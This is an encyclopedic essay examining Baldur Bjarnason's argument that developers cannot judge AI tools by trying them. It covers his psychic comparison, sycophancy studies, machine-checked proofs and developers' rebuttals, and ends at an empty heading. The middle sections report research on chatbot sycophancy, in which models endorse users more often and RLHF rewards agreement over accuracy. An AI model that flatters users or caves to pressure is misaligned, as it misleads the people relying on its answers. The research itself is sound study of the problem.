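# Baldur Bjarnason's essay "Trusting your own judgement on 'AI' is a huge risk"

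## The essay and the earlier comparison of chatbots to psychics

The Icelandic web developer and writer Baldur Bjarnason published the essay "Trusting your own judgement on 'AI' is a huge risk" on his website in June 2025. He argues that people cannot find out whether AI tools help them by trying the tools, because doing so triggers biases that distort their judgement. He advises software developers to hold off until impartial researchers have studied the matter.

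The tools Bjarnason discusses run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of a given text. A chatbot is an LLM set up for conversation. A coding agent is an LLM set up to write, run and change program code over many steps with little supervision. Bjarnason objects to self-experimentation, which means judging a tool or treatment by using it oneself and noting what seems to happen. This produces a self-report, a person's own estimate of an effect such as hours saved, which can differ from the measured effect. Medicine usually addresses this problem with randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment so that researchers can compare similar groups.

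Bjarnason lives and works in Hveragerði, in southern Iceland, and has built websites for more than twenty-five years. He has no formal training in computer science. In *Interview with Baldur Bjarnason on writing, AI and media*, he says he studied interactive media in Britain, took a doctorate, and then worked mostly on technical problems in publishing and education. He began to research generative models (programs that produce text or images) around the time GitHub announced Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. He was hopeful at first and had ideas about using machine learning to find bugs, but he was horrified by how far the products fell short of what was promised. His self-published 2023 book, *The Intelligence Illusion*, grew out of that research. The second edition, subtitled "Why generative models are bad for business", has 290 pages, including 38 pages of references. Bjarnason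 earns part of his living from such writing, so he also has a stake in the dispute, though a far smaller one than the companies that sell the models.

Bjarnason had made much of the 2025 argument two years earlier. His 2023 list, *My writing on AI; the story so far*, pointed readers to essays on the poor quality of productivity research and on the ways chatbots lead people to treat them as persons. The 2025 essay, at 3,600 words, drew so many replies that he stopped trying to keep up. After some days away from it, he wrote a short version, *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do*, which reduces the case to four connected problems: misleading personal trials, weak research, a financial bubble that biases institutions, and peers who only half understand the technology. The worry about personal trials goes back furthest, to his 2023 essay "The LLMentalist Effect",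 which compared chatbots to psychics who pretend to read minds.

### The psychic's reading and the chatbot conversation

Many people, some of them technically expert, had become convinced that chatbots reason, but Bjarnason could find nothing in the design of an LLM that would explain it. He thought that either the industry had stumbled on a new kind of mind that works on unknown principles, or the intelligence was an illusion in the mind of the user. He considered the illusion far more likely and proposed a mechanism for it, which he called the "LLMentalist effect", combining LLM with "mentalist", a performer who appears to read minds. The idea came partly from the way enthusiasts talked, with a mixture of awe, disbelief and dread that reminded him of people who had just been to a psychic.

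The mechanism centres on subjective validation, the tendency to judge a statement accurate because it feels personally relevant. Its best-known form is the Barnum effect, also called the Forer effect, in which people accept a generic description as a specific and accurate one of themselves. Almost anyone will agree with "You tend to be hard on yourself", for example, and few notice that it fits other people equally well. Psychics build whole sessions from such statements, a technique known as cold reading, and Bjarnason lists several related tactics. A psychic may credit a client with a trait and its opposite, as in "calm, but angry when provoked", or ask a question such as "you don't play the piano?", which seems right whichever way the client answers. In "shotgunning", the psychic makes many guesses in quick succession, and the client remembers the one that was correct.

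Bjarnason divides a psychic's performance into six stages and finds a counterpart to each in the use of a chatbot. First, the audience selects itself. People who think psychics are frauds rarely buy a ticket, and AI sceptics seldom try a chatbot or leave after one try, so the keenest users are those already open to the idea of machine intelligence. The second stage sets the audience's expectations. At a psychic's show, the lights go down, an announcer praises the performer, and the audience already believes that the spirits start out faint and sometimes err. Publicity for chatbots similarly leads users to expect glimmers of intelligence, while phrases like "it's early days", and the word "hallucination" for a false statement, excuse mistakes before they happen.

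Next the psychic finds a target by making a statement that is probably true of somebody in a given row and turning to whoever reacts. Chatbot users make themselves the target by typing a prompt, which gives the model a context to fit its reply to. Bjarnason thinks most people take the answer, or rephrase the request until they get what they want, and then leave. The effect takes hold of those who stay to converse. A psychic tests a client with a burst of questions and watches for signs of recognition, but chatbot users do this testing on themselves as they read a reply that seems to address exactly their situation. Bjarnason argues that it is only the sort of reply that texts like theirs tend to receive in the training data.

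After that, each question brings another reply that feels apt. The user connects the words to his or her own case and grows more convinced with every round. The psychic's client ends up telling friends about an uncanny experience, while the chatbot's user becomes an advocate who explains away failures and resents criticism. Nobody has to plan a deception for this to happen. Bjarnason quotes the story of a postgraduate student who practised astrology to great acclaim until a delighted client praised a horoscope that he later found he had cast wrongly. The student had taught himself cold reading without knowing it. Bjarnason suspects that chatbot developers fooled themselves in a similar way.

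The comparison with psychics is persuasive about how a person could come to overrate a chatbot, but much less so about the chatbot's answers. A Barnum statement works because it is true of nearly everyone, whereas an answer about one clause in a particular lease would be useless to someone with a different question. Bjarnason anticipated this objection, arguing that the training data are so vast that a model has a response, or a variation of one, for almost anything, so its answers look specific while remaining "statistically generic". But "generic" here means typical of texts on a subject rather than true of everybody. A typical answer to a specific question may well be right, as a doctor's usual advice for a common complaint often is. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a given answer deserves the user's high opinion of it.

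### Human ratings and the reward for agreement

Bjarnason argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) explains why a program with no intention to deceive would produce the lines of a cold reader. In this method, people rank alternative outputs of an LLM. Developers use the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict what people will rank highly, and then adjust the LLM so that its outputs score well. Bjarnason pointed out that a ranking applies to a whole answer and doesn't identify which sentence is false. He added that the raters are mostly low-paid workers without the expertise or time to check facts, so they judge answers by tone and sentence structure, and the model learns to sound accurate. He concluded that RLHF in effect trains chatbots to produce validation statements.

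He had no measurements to support this step, but researchers have since studied a closely related problem, sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them excessively. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where an online community had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants rated the affirming answers as higher in quality, trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again. An earlier version of the same title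 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which covers two of the three experiments, reported that quality ratings were 9% higher for the affirming answers.

That bonus is modest, but a training process that optimizes for ratings would still favor it. The same experiments suggest that Bjarnason may have been wrong to stress tone as the cause. When Cheng and colleagues varied the style of the replies between warm and machine-like, it made no significant difference to how far an affirming answer convinced people that they were in the right, so the agreement itself seems to have persuaded them.

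Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested one chatbot model with four sets of instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy first and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence. The baseline had no special instructions, and the other two versions were told to flatter the user, one mildly and one heavily. In tests where a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the heavy flatterer. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions without pressure. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. They rated the objective version lower than the baseline for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 on a five-point scale) and for respect.

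In a separate experiment with 198 people who wanted feedback on emails they had written, Naveed and Fain detected no effect of the chatbot's manner on the quality of the final drafts, which an automated grader scored, although approval varied with its manner in another task. Because accuracy and approval came from different tasks, the experiments do not show whether anyone would knowingly choose a less accurate assistant. The instructions changed both the chatbot's warmth and its readiness to agree, so participants may have disliked bluntness rather than disagreement.

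Users also have some resistance to flattery. In the Naveed and Fain experiments, neither the mildly nor the heavily flattering version got significantly better ratings than the baseline, which was already quite agreeable. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants noticed when replies became more sycophantic. They rated supportive but balanced answers as the warmest, and warmth ratings generally fell as the flattery increased from there. One participant in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) compared an assistant that always agreed to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. A person can also like a chatbot without believing it. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to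 continue with. Of the 500, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

This partly supports Bjarnason's account of RLHF. People do reward answers for something other than accuracy, and Naveed and Fain cite earlier work that found the same bias towards agreement in human preference data, the kind of data used to train reward models. But agreeing with a user is different from making a Barnum statement. A chatbot can flatter a user about the third paragraph of her essay in terms that apply to no other essay, and none of these experiments tested whether training on ratings makes answers more generic. Bjarnason's argument also applies only to tasks where the reward depends on a person's opinion. When a program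 can check the answer, a developer can reward correctness directly, so a confident tone earns no reward.

Bjarnason also held that intelligence gives no protection and may do harm. People who believe themselves too clever to be fooled use their cleverness to explain how the psychic's or chatbot's abilities could be real, while people with a humbler view of their own abilities say "neat trick" and move on. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the effects of sycophancy persisted when the researchers controlled for demographics, personality and prior familiarity with AI, so familiarity did not protect people. The effects were stronger in people who had a positive attitude to AI and in those who thought their adviser objective, which fits Bjarnason's view that being fooled depends largely on belief in the speaker. His suggestion that clever people are *more* susceptible rests on his observation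 of psychics' clients, and the traits that Cheng and colleagues list do not include measured intelligence.

### Machine-checked proofs

"The LLMentalist Effect" claims that the intelligence people perceive in an LLM exists only in their own minds. It also makes a weaker claim, that users' impressions are poor evidence of what an LLM can do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, endorsed the whole essay a year after it appeared. In *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?* he called it "both damning and correct", citing the models' crude errors, their fabrications and their inability to check their own facts. Such failures are good evidence that a system is unreliable, but they do not establish that its successes are imaginary. Testing that requires a success that does not depend on anybody's impression.

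Mathematics now offers some. On 23 November 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent of an n × n grid of numbers. Both are sums of products of entries, one from each row and column, but the determinant gives some of the products a minus sign. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only as a fixed power of n, and that Valiant conjectured this is not true of the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n because n^k equals exp(k × log n).

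An internal version of Claude, Anthropic's LLM, found the argument and wrote the 70-page paper. According to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026), it also translated the proof into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a formal language with a program that checks whether each step follows from what precedes it. OpenAI's paper has a formal version too. As 新智元 explains in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a person still has to confirm that the theorem's statement and definitions in Lean are the ones the mathematicians meant. The validity of the thousands of steps behind the theorem does not depend on a reader's impression of the text.

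This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim. Every stage of the LLMentalist effect needs a person who finds the words meaningful, but Lean accepts or rejects a proof without finding meaning in it, and a confident style makes no difference. "Statistically generic" also describes the result poorly, since nobody had a proof of the conjecture for the model to repeat. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 张 (2026) writes that Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

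A defender of Bjarnason could reply that the checker is only a filter, and that a machine that guesses often enough will hit on something true, like a psychic who is shotgunning. But a psychic's client forgets the misses, whereas Lean rejects a proof for one bad step, so blind guessing would not get through 73,000 lines. A defender could also say that intelligence means conscious understanding, which no proof can demonstrate. That may be so, but then the claim is no longer about what the models can do, and Bjarnason certainly meant it to be. His choice between a new kind of mind and an illusion left out a third possibility, a system that does real reasoning work whether or not it has anything like a mind. He has not retreated from his low estimate of the technology. In *Have I hardened against LLMs?* (2026), posted six months before the proofs, he wrote that his views on it were roughly those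 of his book's first edition and that it was useful only in a narrow set of cases.

None of this refutes the weaker claim. The companies attached Lean code because a reader's impression that a 70-page argument is coherent is not enough, which is close to what Bjarnason says about impressions in general. Most of what people ask of a chatbot, such as advice on a quarrel or a summary of a report, has no equivalent of Lean, and the user's reaction is often the only test anyone applies. A correct proof also doesn't show that the tool makes its user more productive, because a good answer can take more time to obtain and check than it saves. Bjarnason warned in 2023 that people could not rely on user reports to expose the illusion. His 2025 advice requires only that impressions mislead, since a personal trial then settles little, however capable the model is.

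## Why Bjarnason says people cannot judge AI tools by trying them

The 2025 essay begins with *Influence*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini about the techniques salespeople and fundraisers use to make people agree to things. Bjarnason calls the book a turning point and writes that it showed people's thinking can be tricked "no matter how smart you were", in ways that bypass logic and lead to decisions against their own interests. Many of his readers are software developers, who might expect their training in logic to protect them. In 2023 he had suggested that clever people are easier to fool, but in 2025 he argues only that they are not immune, which is much easier to defend.

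Cialdini's evidence is about people who agree to requests for poor reasons, such as receiving a small favour from the person asking or seeing other people agree. It supports the general point about intelligence, but Cialdini did not study how well people judge a tool they use every day. A salesperson has to persuade a customer only once, whereas a developer may use a coding agent for months and have many chances to notice that it is wasting her time. Bjarnason therefore has to explain why long use doesn't correct a mistaken first impression.

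One of Bjarnason's explanations is that people become more attached to a view when they defend it in public, an effect that Cialdini also describes. Bjarnason was replying to another writer's blog post, and he argued that such posts reinforce the writer's belief rather than find out what is true, because the writer states a hardline opinion publicly and then has to defend it. He advised people to ask of anything they read, "what does the author want to believe is true?" A developer who has told her colleagues that an agent doubled her output will find it awkward to report later that it didn't. But the same pressure acts on critics, and Bjarnason had published a book against generative models two years earlier. Public commitment can explain why somebody keeps a mistaken belief about AI, but it doesn't help to identify which beliefs are mistaken.

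### Remedies, drugs and the missing comparison

Bjarnason compares judging AI tools by trying them to judging homeopathy and naturopathy the same way. Homeopaths treat illnesses with substances so diluted that often none of the original is left, yet many patients sincerely report that the remedies work. Most minor illnesses pass without treatment, so a patient who takes a remedy on the fourth day of a cold and feels well on the seventh may credit the remedy, and the next cold will seem to confirm the effect. More experience doesn't help, because the patient never sees the same cold without the remedy. Similarly, a developer who builds a feature with an agent in one afternoon doesn't know how long she would have taken alone. Bjarnason criticized a much-discussed experiment by an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare for having no controls.

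In his follow-up post, Bjarnason added a comparison with pharmaceuticals. Generative models give volatile results, he wrote, and their harms fall unevenly, so nobody can learn from personal use what they will do to an organisation or a society. Volatility can mislead even one person about their own results. In a hypothetical case, a coding agent saves a developer 30 minutes on each of eight tasks but adds three hours to each of two others, because she has to trace a fault through code she didn't write. Although she loses two hours overall, she remembers the tool working eight times out of ten.

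Volatility makes short trials unreliable even for people who remember every result. With these figures, the agent wastes more time than it saves if more than one task in seven goes wrong. Suppose each task has a one-in-five chance of going wrong, and many developers each try the agent on ten tasks and keep perfect records. About 38% of them will have at most one bad task and will correctly record that they saved time. They may then recommend the agent to colleagues who will, on average, lose time. After 100 tasks each, only about 8% would have saved time overall, so a long and careful trial would usually give the right answer.

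That result is weaker than Bjarnason's claim that individuals find it "next to impossible" to assess these tools. A developer could even supply the missing comparison herself by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use the agent, much as doctors sometimes run randomised trials on a single patient. She would still know which tasks she had done with help, which might affect how hard she worked, but if she timed each task by the clock, she would be unlikely to get the time wrong by several hours. His objection is strongest against the usual kind of trial, in which someone uses a tool enthusiastically for a week or two and keeps no records.

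Even a perfect personal experiment could miss harm to other people. If an agent saves a developer one hour on a change, but two colleagues each need 40 extra minutes to review it, the team loses 20 minutes while the developer records a gain. In May 2026, Bjarnason compared LLMs to leaded petrol in *All Writing*, his website's feed. He wrote that they might benefit an individual with decades of expertise, provided that nobody else used them, but that the results would be catastrophic once everybody did. This part of his case would hold even for a developer with no psychological biases.

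Comparing AI tools to homeopathy leads to different expectations than comparing them to a new drug. A homeopathic remedy usually has no active ingredient, so there is good reason to expect no benefit beyond a placebo effect. A promising drug does something, and researchers have to find out whether its benefits exceed its side effects. Coding agents are more like drugs, because they produce code that runs. The drug comparison leaves open the question that Bjarnason says nobody has yet studied properly, but he assumes an answer to it when he calls the enthusiasm for AI "effectively a homeopathic superstition".

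### Weak research and borrowed opinions

Bjarnason doubts that developers who distrust their own trials can rely on published studies instead. He considers research on technology, software and productivity extremely poor and mostly marketing, and says it often copies the tactics of the homeopathy industry. He adds that most people in tech lack the training to judge studies in their own field. His argument depends on both points, because developers who could pick out the good studies could ignore the rest.

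The follow-up offers little evidence for either ("You may disagree with this, but you'd be wrong"), though some of Bjarnason's opponents share his low opinion of the research. Simon Willison, a developer who thought Bjarnason was ignoring clear evidence that the tools were useful, wrote in the discussion on frontpage that most of the academic papers he had read on software productivity were disappointing and that the field was notoriously hard to measure. Another commenter objected that one study of Copilot, a Microsoft product, was done by Microsoft employees on other Microsoft employees, and mentioned a separate study suggesting that Copilot raised error rates by 41%. A reader without training in research methods would have trouble deciding how much weight to give either study. The problem is older than AI, as Bjarnason noted when he called the long dispute over the programming language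 TypeScript largely "anecdotal gossip".

However, if research in the field is mostly marketing, critics cannot use it freely either, and Bjarnason promotes his own book as the product of in-depth research. He could reply that marketing exaggerates benefits, so findings of harm from inside the industry deserve more trust than findings of benefit. That rule is sensible, but it assumes that careful readers can use weak research as evidence if they correct for its flaws, a more hopeful view than the one in his follow-up.

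Many people never read the studies and ask their colleagues instead. Bjarnason thinks that people who half understand something rely on peers and authority figures to turn what they observe into beliefs, and that in tech those people are "almost certain to be wrong or substantially biased" about generative models. He also thinks that partial understanding makes a belief durable, because the gaps let people adapt it to their other beliefs. In a forum post entitled *Trusting your own judgement on AI is a huge risk*, one reader suggested that the point might matter well beyond programming because the companies promoting the models are rich, American and unfriendly to the European Union.

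For this to work, the colleagues' errors have to point in the same direction. The average opinion of fifty developers may be quite accurate if they misjudge an agent independently, some too favourably and some too harshly. But if they all rely on short, uncontrolled trials and have read the same publicity, their opinions together may be worth little more than one. Bjarnason's fear of the second case is plausible, since self-experimentation exposes everyone to similar biases. But he doesn't estimate how strongly developers' errors are correlated, and programmers argue loudly about AI, which suggests that they don't all lean the same way.

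Imitation can spread a practice that does not work. A short item on Willison's blog, *Quack Remedies Spread Faster Because They Don't Work*, describes how this could happen in medicine. Most people eventually get better and credit the treatment, while others copy the treatments they see people use. Someone using a useless remedy stays ill longer, which gives others more time to copy it. Similarly, a developer whom an agent slows down would spend more hours visibly using it, although whether coding tools spread this way is guesswork.

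A developer who rejects AI tools because people she respects reject them is relying on her peers just as an enthusiast does. So far, the argument gives developers a reason to be uncertain about the benefits, but Bjarnason needs something more to show that they should avoid the tools.

### Waiting for impartial studies

According to passages quoted on frontpage, Bjarnason wrote that the field's only recourse was "scientific studies by impartial researchers". Because these take time, he argued that developers have a responsibility to hold off on AI tools in the meantime, "much like we do with promising drugs". He wanted researchers to examine side effects and adverse interactions before people adopted the tools.

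Uncertainty alone doesn't justify avoiding AI tools, because people who avoid a useful tool lose its benefits. Doctors hold back untested drugs because they usually consider the harm from a bad drug worse than the delay of a good one, though they sometimes make exceptions for patients who have no other hope. Bjarnason gives a similar reason for caution in the follow-up. He expects massive harm to education, healthcare, social services and the creative industries. He also warns that if companies stop hiring beginner programmers, there will be no senior programmers later. He says the models cost far more to run than they earn, and that the infrastructure they need is crowding out attempts at an energy transition in countries such as Ireland and Iceland.

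If Bjarnason is right about these harms, even developers whom the tools help have a reason for restraint. But the harms are effects on whole societies, which he says individuals cannot discover for themselves, so his claims about them need the same kind of research as the claims of benefit. Someone who doubted both would have to judge which mistake is easier to reverse. A developer can start using an agent next year if the research is favourable, whereas a profession that has stopped training beginners may take a decade to recover. This is probably the best argument for his advice, though it applies much more to an employer's hiring policy than to one programmer's choice of tools.

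A larger problem is that Bjarnason tells developers to wait for work by impartial researchers, but his account of the AI bubble, if correct, means there are none at present. He says universities, governments and other institutions have bought into AI so completely that everybody is biased. In his view, people who are not biased themselves still have a manager, an organisation or a funder that is, and researchers who try to be impartial feel a need to protect their careers, perhaps unconsciously. He argues that outsiders cannot tell how far this has affected any particular study, so "we have to assume it affects all of them", including studies by friends.

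In the follow-up, Bjarnason partly avoids the contradiction by changing what people should wait for, from research to the moment when "the bubble pops". A crash might leave researchers freer to report bad results, but it would not reveal whether the tools work. The dot-com crash of 2000 ruined many internet companies without showing that the web was useless. On Bjarnason's stated terms, developers would have to wait for a crash and then for the studies, with no date for either.

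The two pieces of advice are easier to reconcile if the bubble affects every study without making every study worthless. Drug companies pay for many medical trials, so medicine limits what researchers with an interest in the result can do. Besides randomising the treatment, trials often keep patients and doctors from knowing who has received the drug, and journals expect researchers to declare in advance which outcome they will measure. A sponsor can still withhold an unwelcome result, but it has much less freedom than somebody writing a testimonial. Readers can also consider whose interests a finding serves. If an AI company reports that its own product brought no benefit, the report is more believable because the company had a financial interest in finding the opposite.

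On this reading, people should trust a study according to how well its design resists bias, and they can start doing so before a crash. Bjarnason does not go that far, and his statement that "everybody is biased" mostly rules it out. Yet his comparison with drugs makes sense only if studies by imperfect people can settle some questions. His advice to abstain therefore depends heavily on his claims about research and money. If developers already have even a few well-designed studies, they can doubt their own impressions and still have evidence to use.

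### His position in 2026

In early 2026 a reader of *The Intelligence Illusion* asked Bjarnason whether his views on LLMs had hardened. His reply, "Have I hardened against LLMs?", was on his website by early February, and a copy elsewhere is dated May. His low opinion of the technology had hardly changed. He thought the details varied between versions but the fundamental problems remained, including fabrications, poor security and behaviour too unpredictable for managers to plan around. He did not condemn people who have to use the tools to keep their jobs.

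Bjarnason's opinion of the software industry had become harsher. He compared his book to a report on lead paint that lists sickness and death among the dangers and briefly notes that the paint might make production slightly cheaper. In his comparison, most readers respond by asking about the savings. He thought his peers had done much the same with LLMs, ignoring serious harms because they believed the tools would raise their productivity by 5–10%.

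In 2025 Bjarnason argued mainly that developers cannot know whether the tools help them. His reply puts more emphasis on the harms, which he considers decisive because the benefits developers perceive would be minor even if they were real. But he can't know that the benefits are minor if nobody can measure them, and the comparison with lead paint would be much weaker if the saving were half the cost of production.

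Bjarnason conceded more in his March 2026 essay "The two worlds of programming". He wrote that developers who say LLMs make them more productive "*are* right", in the sense that LLMs make "work that doesn't matter easier". He complained that monopolies, subscriptions and customer lock-in protect companies from the consequences of bad software, so the tools merely speed up a dysfunctional process. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that caused computer failures around the world and whose share price later rose above its peak from before the failures. He thought that people who already considered the industry dysfunctional saw LLMs as a threat, while those who thought it was doing well saw them as progress. If so, the two sides could agree on every measurement of speed and still disagree about whether the software was worth making. This explanation differs from the one he gave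 in 2025, when he compared the same developers to patients who credit a remedy for a recovery it did not cause.

In his reply to the reader, Bjarnason himself says that speech recognition and transcription models are pretty much the only useful product of the AI boom. Their output needs a lot of editing, he writes, but they cut the work of transcribing audio "by a substantial margin", as long as people avoid OpenAI's Whisper, which he says still regularly makes things up. He cites no trial for this and presents it as a personal conclusion, the kind of evidence he had told developers not to trust. Still, the claim is quite believable, because anyone can compare the transcript with the recording, and typing out an hour of speech by hand takes so long that it would be hard to be mistaken about a large saving.

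## Why many developers rejected the argument

Programmers discussed Bjarnason's essay at length on Hacker News, a news and discussion site popular in the software industry, and many thought it a bad argument. Not all of these critics were AI enthusiasts. In the copy of the thread on frontpage, rblatz calls the essay "a trash article", and peterashford, who thinks commercial technology has often done damage and expects AI to do the same, also rejects it. On peterashford's reading, Bjarnason starts from truisms about human psychology and ends by telling everyone to do nothing until science declares the tools safe. Bjarnason did not answer these critics individually, so the best replies often come from other commenters.

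### Reading and testing code

A programmer can run a program and see whether it works, whereas someone who is pleased with a horoscope has little to check it against. The commenter lolc pointed out that programmers were discussing the quality of their work long before LLMs existed, and asked whether they had been deluding themselves about code review, in which a second programmer reads each change. Others argued that programming already resembles experimental science, because programmers predict what code will do, run it, and revise their ideas when the result surprises them. They said a tool is probably useful if its output usually passes such checks.

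Thomas Ptacek, who took part in the thread as tptacek, wrote in a June 2025 article that programmers have always been responsible for the code they add to a product, and that reading other people's code is part of the job. Willison quoted the article on his blog.

This is a good answer to the comparison with psychics. A Barnum statement only has to feel right, whereas a function that adds up an invoice wrongly will fail a test however much the programmer likes it. But the test doesn't show how long the programmer would have taken without the tool, or how much trouble the code will cause later. In the discussion that itsadok (2025) started with *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library*, a programmer called diggan admits to being bad at mathematics. When a game needs a difficult calculation, diggan writes tests for what the function should return, asks an LLM for the function, and keeps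 it if the tests pass. The tests show that the function works for those inputs, but not that diggan is now "kind of locked into using LLMs" for any later change. Diggan has probably still gained, because the alternative was to leave the calculation out, but the tests don't show that either.

Reading code is a weaker check than running it. In the same discussion, aiono argued that people are less critical of anything that looks like what they expected, and suggested planting bugs in changes to test whether reviewers notice. Another participant, sarchertech, had just finished a program for moving data with heavy help from AI, and estimated that the work went almost twice as fast. But the code contained at least four subtle bugs that a less experienced developer would probably have released. Reviewers know only about the bugs they catch, so they can easily overestimate how many they catch. Planted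 bugs would let them estimate how many they miss. A reviewer who finds eight of ten planted bugs and four real ones has probably missed about one real bug, if the real ones are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

Even perfect tests would cover only the programmer's own code. The commenter vouaobrasil thought LLMs might help the best tenth of programmers improve their software but make everyone else's worse, so most of the software people use would deteriorate. The one-tenth figure is a guess. Willison replied that he couldn't imagine how anyone would stop programmers from using LLMs, and would rather work on keeping software good now that the tools exist.

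### Bjarnason's own biases

Willison also suggested that Bjarnason reread the essay's opening, about how easily people fool themselves, and ask whether he was "falling victim to what it describes". The commenter supern0va was puzzled that Bjarnason told others to wait for research when he had already published a book on why generative models are bad for business. Another commenter, dist-epoch, quoted the book's web page, where Bjarnason calls most of the hype "bullshit" and predicts more con artists, and remarked drily that Bjarnason must have scientific research to support this.

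The charge of inconsistency is fair. If personal impressions of AI mislead people, then Bjarnason's low opinion of it deserves no special trust, and neither does the opinion of anyone who got it from him. But the charge doesn't weaken his claim that such impressions mislead people, since his own bias would be another example. Critics who say that his beliefs have blinded him to the evidence already accept that this can happen to an intelligent person who works with software every day, so they need some reason to think it hasn't happened to them. Willison writes often and publicly about the usefulness of LLMs, so he has a position to defend as well.

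A sceptic can apply the argument to himself and still accept it. In *I Think I'm Done Thinking About genAI For Now*, Glyph describes his own experiences of generative AI as extremely bad, but calls them "barely even anecdata". He worries that some people he knows have become worse at critical thinking after using the tools intensively, but admits that such a correlation proves little. Those people's own experiences were neutral to positive, and he could find no evidence that categorically refuted them.

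### TypeScript and the research on programming languages

Several commenters thought the argument would also rule out nearly all other programming tools, because programmers choose them without scientific trials. tengbretson asked whether peer-reviewed research had ever shown that an excavator digs foundations better than a shovel. rblatz thought that anyone who applied Bjarnason's argument consistently could not choose between Java, Python and Rust, or even start a company.

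The excavator is a poor comparison for AI tools. It does in an hour what would take a person with a shovel several days, and nobody needs a controlled trial to detect a difference that large. People disagree about whether AI tools make such a difference. sarchertech put the improvement at 10–20% on large, long-lived programs, which is small enough that a developer could easily imagine it or fail to notice it.

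Programming languages are a closer match, and Bjarnason himself dismissed the arguments over TypeScript as gossip. TypeScript is Microsoft's extension of JavaScript, the main language of interactive web pages. It adds static types, which state what sort of data each part of a program handles, such as a number or text. A checking program can then find mismatches before the code runs. In plain JavaScript, which is dynamically typed, a mismatch usually appears only when the program reaches the faulty line.

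On Hacker News, flatline objected that decades of research had shown that static types improve productivity and correctness. Dan42 agreed that there had been decades of research but said that the studies, taken together, showed no significant productivity gain for either statically or dynamically typed languages. kristianc thought the example was ironic, since static typing exists precisely because developers don't trust their instincts.

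*Literature review on the benefits of static types*, by the programmer Dan Luu, largely supports Dan42. Most of the experiments Luu examined found little or no effect, and in several the differences between programmers were much larger than those between languages. In one by the researcher Hanenberg, 49 people spent 27 hours programming in a language he had invented for the experiment, some with static types and some without. Types made no difference to how long the main task took, and a smaller task went faster without them.

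Only three of the controlled experiments found an effect big enough to matter in practice, and Luu saw serious problems with each. In one, engineers had 90 minutes to design a small circuit. Of the nine who used Verilog, a language without distinct types, five produced a design that passed every test. None of the five who used VHDL, which has distinct types, finished in time. But engineers rarely have to complete a design in 90 minutes, and the extra effort VHDL requires at the start might be worthwhile in a longer project.

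Studies of existing software had different faults. One study of 729 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, ranked TypeScript as the safest language. But its three leading "TypeScript" projects were actually written in C++. GitHub had misclassified their translation files, which hold text for menus and messages, as TypeScript, and such files seldom contain bugs. Luu wrote the review before the language Rust was stable, so it leaves out more recent work. It still shows how little researchers had established about a question that programmers had argued over for decades.

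Both sides can use this history. Programmers adopted typed languages without good evidence, and few people would call that irresponsible. If they had followed Bjarnason's advice, they might still be waiting for that evidence. But they were also very sure of benefits that experiments could barely detect. Luu likes static types but has not noticed higher productivity or fewer bugs from using them.

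Bjarnason can answer the objection that his argument proves too much if the evidence he demands depends on how much harm a tool could do. A team that wrongly chooses TypeScript loses a little time, whereas he believes generative models threaten schools and hospitals.

### The cost of waiting

Some critics accepted that their impressions might be wrong and still saw no reason to hold off. One commenter, peterashford, thought the reasonable course was to assess AI carefully and proceed cautiously while evidence accumulated. Another, colonCapitalDee, accepted the risk of being mistaken as "the price you pay for having an opinion" and planned to use AI, listen to other users, and follow the scientific consensus once there was one.

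A general rule against using coding agents would also delay research on them. Somebody has to use the agents before anyone can study them, and a trial whose participants have never used one mainly measures how beginners cope. Drug trials also depend on early users, since volunteers take a drug before regulators approve it. Bjarnason's comparison with promising drugs therefore leaves room for a minority of careful early users, provided they record what happens.

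In *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*, Willison (2026) thought much of the hostility to AI among developers was justified. But he warned that letting others persuade you that the tools aren't useful, or that the whole thing will soon blow over, was "a very real risk to your future career". He was recommending an article by the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who argued that programming had changed for good even if the AI companies never recovered their money and the stock market crashed, which would leave little reason to wait for the bubble to pop.

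Willison's warning could be right even if the tools saved no time, because employers may insist on experience with them for other reasons. The warning is therefore a reason to learn the tools, but it is not evidence that they work. That reason is weaker if the tools are quick to learn, since a developer who could catch up in a month would lose little by waiting a year.

### The Cloudflare login library

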